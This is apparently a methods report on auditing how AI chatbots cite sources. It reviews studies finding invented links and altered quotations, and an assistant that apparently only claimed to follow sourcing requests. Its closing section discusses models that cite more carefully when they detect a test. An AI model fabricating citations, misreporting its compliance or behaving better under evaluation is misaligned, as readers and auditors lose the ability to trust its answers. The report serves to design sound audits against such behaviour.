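- The rate of dead or invented links is the share of cited addresses that don't open. An auditor should count the invented ones separately, because they are fabrications.
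- The rate of needless refusals is the share of requested facts with a known source that the model declines to give.

A model can do well on one of these measures by doing badly on another. If it linked every claim to the council's home page, it would have perfect coverage and no dead links, but almost no precision. If it declined every question, it would never give a bad citation.

An auditor therefore also needs to know what share of the claims that need a source have one that opens and supports them. If no claim has more than one citation, this overall compliance rate equals coverage multiplied by precision.

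Suppose that an audit finds 400 claims that need a source. Of these, 340 carry a citation, 320 of the cited pages open, and 272 of those pages support the claim. Compliance is 68%, but an auditor who took a shortcut would have reported a higher figure:

| What the auditor counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that carry a citation (coverage) | 340 of 400 | 85% |
| Citations that open | 320 of 340 | 94% |
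| Opened pages that support the claim | 272 of 320 | 85% |
| Citations that support the claim (precision) | 272 of 340 | 80% |
| Claims with a source that opens and supports them (compliance) | 272 of 400 | 68% |

A company could truthfully advertise that 94% of its links work, although nearly a third of the claims that needed a source had no adequate one.

The 68% comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 400), or about 4.6 percentage points. This assumes the claims are independent, but claims in one answer often share a source and so pass or fail together. If the 400 claims came from 100 answers with four claims each, and results within an answer had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be √(1 + 3 × 0.3) times as large, or about 6.3 points. An auditor with limited time should therefore ask more questions rather than extract more claims from each answer.

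Suppose the questions also covered 150 facts for which the auditor had already found a source, and the model withheld 18 of those facts. Its rate of needless refusals would be 12%. Counting facts instead of whole answers gives the model credit for supplying the opening date when it withholds only the cost.

### Compliance by trigger

An overall figure can hide poor results on the claims that matter most. The same 272 supported claims might break down like this, with each claim counted once, under its most serious trigger:

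| Trigger | Claims needing a source | Adequately sourced | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 240 | 180 | 75% |
| Quotations and attributed views | 140 | 84 | 60% |
| Accusations | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 400 | 272 | 68% |

Of the 20 accusations in this sample, 12 lack an adequate source. That is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. To reduce the margin to five points, the auditor would need around 370 accusations, far more than ordinary questions are likely to produce. She would have to ask specifically about people connected with scandals, including whistleblowers such as Brian Hood, whom a model may confuse with the culprits.

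No published audit appears to score compliance separately for each kind of claim that triggers the rule. Existing audits measure how often AI systems cite badly, but they can't show whether a model is more careful about accusations than about opening dates.

### Audits from 2026

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, one of the most recent audits, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. They sometimes presented outdated information as current, or the rules in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

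Asking every day is a good method, because an auditor who asks a chatbot only once may get unusually good or bad answers. But Full Fact assesses citations as part of transparency, which also includes admitting uncertainty and separating fact from opinion. A chatbot could do better on transparency by hedging more, even if its citations got no better.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. They wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The results are encouraging about accuracy, but a chatbot can reject a false story and still cite a page that doesn't support the correction.

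### The broadcasters' study

The most detailed evidence on sourcing in news answers comes from an older study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Some broadcasters added questions of their own.

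In all, 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to the others, without knowing which assistant had written them. They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and applied a similar standard to sourcing. The results for the shared questions were:

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
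|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a wrong or unverifiable sourcing claim, such as "according to Radio France" with no link to Radio France. The broadcasters may have encouraged this by beginning each question with a request to use their own sources where possible. The researchers suspect that Gemini only claimed to comply. An auditor could test this by asking half the questions without the request.

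Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. One answer outside that figure, to a broadcaster's own question, changed a union leader's complaint about "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of all questions, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. This suggests the assistants rarely declined even when they had no good source, though it doesn't show how many refusals were needless.

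The 31% is a share of answers, so it isn't comparable with citation precision, which is a share of citations. An answer with one seriously bad citation counts the same as an answer with ten. If every answer had five citations, and each citation had an independent 93% chance of being good, about 30% of answers would contain a bad one. A model could therefore do badly on the broadcasters' measure and fairly well on citation precision, or the reverse if its errors were concentrated in a few answers.

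In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237 between the two studies. Chance alone would not easily explain that drop, but the questions had also changed. The broadcasters had to agree on them further in advance, so fewer were about rapidly developing stories, which are hard for assistants.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. The Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names from the journalists guards against favouring one assistant over another, but the journalists could still be too harsh on all of them. The EBU said in its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the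 research on a rolling basis.

### A list of sourcing failures

The study's companion guide is useful to anyone designing an audit. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, describe 14 ways in which sourcing fails and four in which quotations fail. They can be sorted by what the auditor has to check:

| What to check | Failures |
|---|---|
| Is there a source? | No sources at all; a key claim without one |
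| Can the reader open it? | An invented source or link; a source that is hard to access |
| Does it support the claim? | The source doesn't contain or support the claim |
| Is it suitable? | Irrelevant; out of date; the wrong kind, such as satire; poor editorial control; partisan without disclosure; too many or too few sources |
| Is the credit accurate? | Wrongly stating that an outlet has no coverage; crediting an outlet without a link to it; crediting an outlet with a news agency's report |
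| Is the quotation accurate? | Invented; altered; given to the wrong speaker; not marked as a quotation |

The guide treats a source in another language as hard to access. In its example, Copilot supports an English answer with a German documentary, which an English speaker would struggle to check. This objection is fair for a video, but an auditor should accept a document in another language if the model quotes and translates the relevant passage.

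The guide also criticises Gemini for telling a Dutch broadcaster that Türkiye's status in the European Union was too widely known to need a link. Yezza and colleagues object to the tone, and the study counted any answer without a direct source as having a significant sourcing issue. But under a common-knowledge exemption, Gemini could reasonably have omitted the link if the broadcaster had not asked for its own sources. An auditor therefore needs to label which claims trigger the rule before counting missing links.

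### The Tow Center test

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, reports a February 2025 test of whether AI search tools could find the source of a passage. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose excerpts for which Google listed the original among its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine.

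The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3 also gave 154 citations that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions, and also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often. A test that counted only correct answers would therefore have ranked the paid and free versions in the opposite order from a test that counted only errors.

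A person could find a source for every excerpt, but some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their websites. An auditor should therefore check that a model could reach the source before calling a refusal needless.

The researchers submitted each excerpt to each tool only once. Few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and the test didn't measure whether sources support the claims in an ordinary answer. Like the broadcasters' study, it is more than a year old, so its error rates probably don't describe current systems.

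### Links in research reports

Deep research agents are AI systems that search at length and write long reports with many citations. Rao and colleagues found that these agents invented web addresses more often than ordinary models with search did. More citations did not make each one more reliable, so an auditor shouldn't give credit for a long list of references.

The share of links that failed to open also varied by subject, from 5.4% in the best field to 11.4% in the worst. An audit limited to the best field would report less than half the failure rate of one limited to the worst.

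Some models seemed to have invented every address that failed to open. Others also cited pages that had once existed, which suggests they had found real pages that later disappeared. Developers can prevent most of these failures. When Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for checking their own links, the share of links that failed to open fell below 1%, though models that were worse at using tools benefited less. The researchers also suggest letting a model cite only addresses it has visited.

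A working link is only the start, since Onweller and colleagues found that many pages on the right topic don't support the claim.

An auditor's software can make real references look invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which had examined 50 survey articles about language models and reported that 17.0% of their citations led to nothing identifiable. That figure was unreliable because the software had read the references from PDF files, where a lost space could break a genuine identifier and a fragment of a table could look like a reference to a missing work. Before accusing a model of fabrication, an auditor should have a person search for a sample of the references that the software failed to find.

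### Correct citations that the model didn't use

A model can cite a source correctly without having used it to reach its answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) examines this problem in legal reasoning, where a model may accurately cite a real case even though its verdict doesn't depend on that case. To detect this, an auditor has to change what the model reads and see whether the verdict changes, because checking that the case exists and says what the model claims can't reveal it.

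One method is to alter the source, as Abbas and colleagues did. An outsider can do this with any chatbot that accepts documents, for example by uploading a copy of the council's accounts with a false cost for the footbridge.

The other method is to remove the source. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for this:

> Pr(claim | document present) − Pr(claim | document removed)

SelfCite uses a related comparison to train models. An outsider who can't see a model's probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, if she controls which documents the model receives. Suppose the model answers 4.2 million in 18 of 20 tries with the accounts and in 3 of 20 without them. The score is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, with a margin of error of about 0.2.

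A document can score low even if the model relied on it. If the accounts and a newspaper both give the cost, removing either one leaves the other, so both may score close to zero. The auditor should also remove them together.

Estimates of how often models attach citations afterwards vary widely. *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats an earlier finding that up to 57% of citations in systems with retrieval were attached this way. Khan and Bhuyan's planted words moved at most 14.8% of citations. These are upper figures from experiments that measured different things, so neither gives a general rate for current chatbots.

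An auditor can't assume that a more accurate model cites more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers, and compared each with the model it was built from. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they could not distinguish the change in unfaithful citations from zero. In the other, the trained agent's rate of unfaithful citations was 3.0 percentage points higher. None of the rewards depended on whether the agent had based the sentence on the passage it cited.

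Auditors should report faithfulness, meaning whether the model based its claim on the page it cites, separately instead of lowering the compliance score for unfaithful citations. A page that supports the claim is useful to a reader even if the model didn't rely on it. But an unfaithful citation is a warning about the model's other answers, because when a model writes from memory and its memory differs from the page, the citation won't support the claim.

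### Disagreements between judges

Auditors can get different results from the same answers by counting claims differently. "Askernes, who designed the footbridge, took a bribe" contains two claims. If the cited page confirms only that she designed it, one auditor may score the sentence as half right, and another may count it as one failed claim.

The decision about which claims need a source can matter even more. If an auditor decided that another 100 uncited claims in the worked example were not common knowledge, compliance would fall from 68% to 54%. Redi and colleagues' paid workers often disagreed about labels, so such differences between auditors are likely. An auditor should write down the labeling rules before seeing the answers, have two people label a sample independently, and publish how often they agree.

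*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link each key claim to specific evidence and point out contradictions between sources. A log of the pages an agent visited isn't enough, because it doesn't show which page supports which claim. These links would greatly reduce an auditor's work, but she should still extract the claims herself, because otherwise a model could avoid scrutiny by not listing an accusation as a key claim.

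Using a language model to judge support makes large audits affordable, but it can badly distort the result. The judges that Leung and colleagues tested wrongly rejected 18% to 47% of good citations and missed about 14% of the subtlest errors. Suppose one of these judges replaced the people who judged the 320 open pages in the worked example. If it wrongly rejected 18% of good citations, it would accept 0.82 × 272 + 0.14 × 48 claims, or about 230, and compliance would appear to be 57%. If it wrongly rejected 47%, compliance would appear to be 38%.

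If people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, the auditor can estimate its error rates and correct for them. In the first case, the number of supported claims is

> (230 − 0.14 × 320) / (1 − 0.18 − 0.14) ≈ 272

This correction gives the right answer only because the error rates are known exactly. If they were estimated from a small sample of verdicts, the correction would add its own margin of error, which the auditor should include.

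### Paywalls and changing pages

Auditors also have to decide how to count pages they can't read. In the worked example, 20 of the cited pages didn't open. If all 20 were behind paywalls and supported their claims, compliance would be 73%, so an auditor without subscriptions could report a range of 68% to 73%. The lower figure is the right one for readers without subscriptions, because they can't check those claims either.

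Sometimes an outsider who follows a claim back through its sources reaches a paywall. In the broadcasters' study, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page for a claim about Elon Musk but didn't link to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited an article in *Le Monde* that only subscribers could read.

Publishers' blocks can also affect the results. Many of the broadcasters normally try to stop AI assistants from reading their websites, but they lifted these blocks during the study. The assistants therefore had better access to the broadcasters' reporting than usual, and might have done worse in everyday use.

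Pages also change after a model cites them. If the council corrects its accounts in June, the auditor who checks a May citation against the new version could reject a good citation or accept a bad one. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the page from the day of the answer, not just its address.

The model's answers change as well. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating one of its audits weeks later will probably produce different answers. Companies update their models, new reporting appears, and results can depend on the user's location, language, subscription and earlier conversation. Outsiders can't verify an audit just by running it again, so the auditor should publish the original answers with the saved sources where copyright allows. Errors don't reliably disappear with time, though. Full Fact (2026) found that chatbots gave misinformation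 about fake content and false claims both before and after it had published articles about them.

### Models that behave differently when tested

An audit is informative only if the model treats the auditor like any other user. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce their pollution only during them. An AI company could similarly make its model cite more carefully on known audit questions, and a model could also learn during training to do so whenever a question looks like a test.

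Full Fact includes its questions and benchmark answers in its report, which lets others check its marking but also lets developers prepare for the next round. An auditor can keep part of each question set secret until the round is over, then publish that part and write new questions.

The wording of a question can also reveal that it is a test. Few people ask a chatbot for a headline, publisher, date and web address all at once. Auditors should use ordinary wording and accounts, and compare the results with answers that volunteers saved from their own conversations. If compliance were 68% in the audit but 50% in volunteers' answers to similar questions, the lower figure would be a better guide to what users get.

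Some checks require the company's help, such as removing a page from a chatbot's live search results to see whether the answer changes. According to Full Fact, the chief executive of Microsoft AI recently told the BBC that letting outside auditors examine AI companies' systems now has wide support. That access would make the test of faithfulness much easier, but the company would also know who was testing its model. An auditor with this access should still ask some questions from an ordinary account, without telling the company which one.
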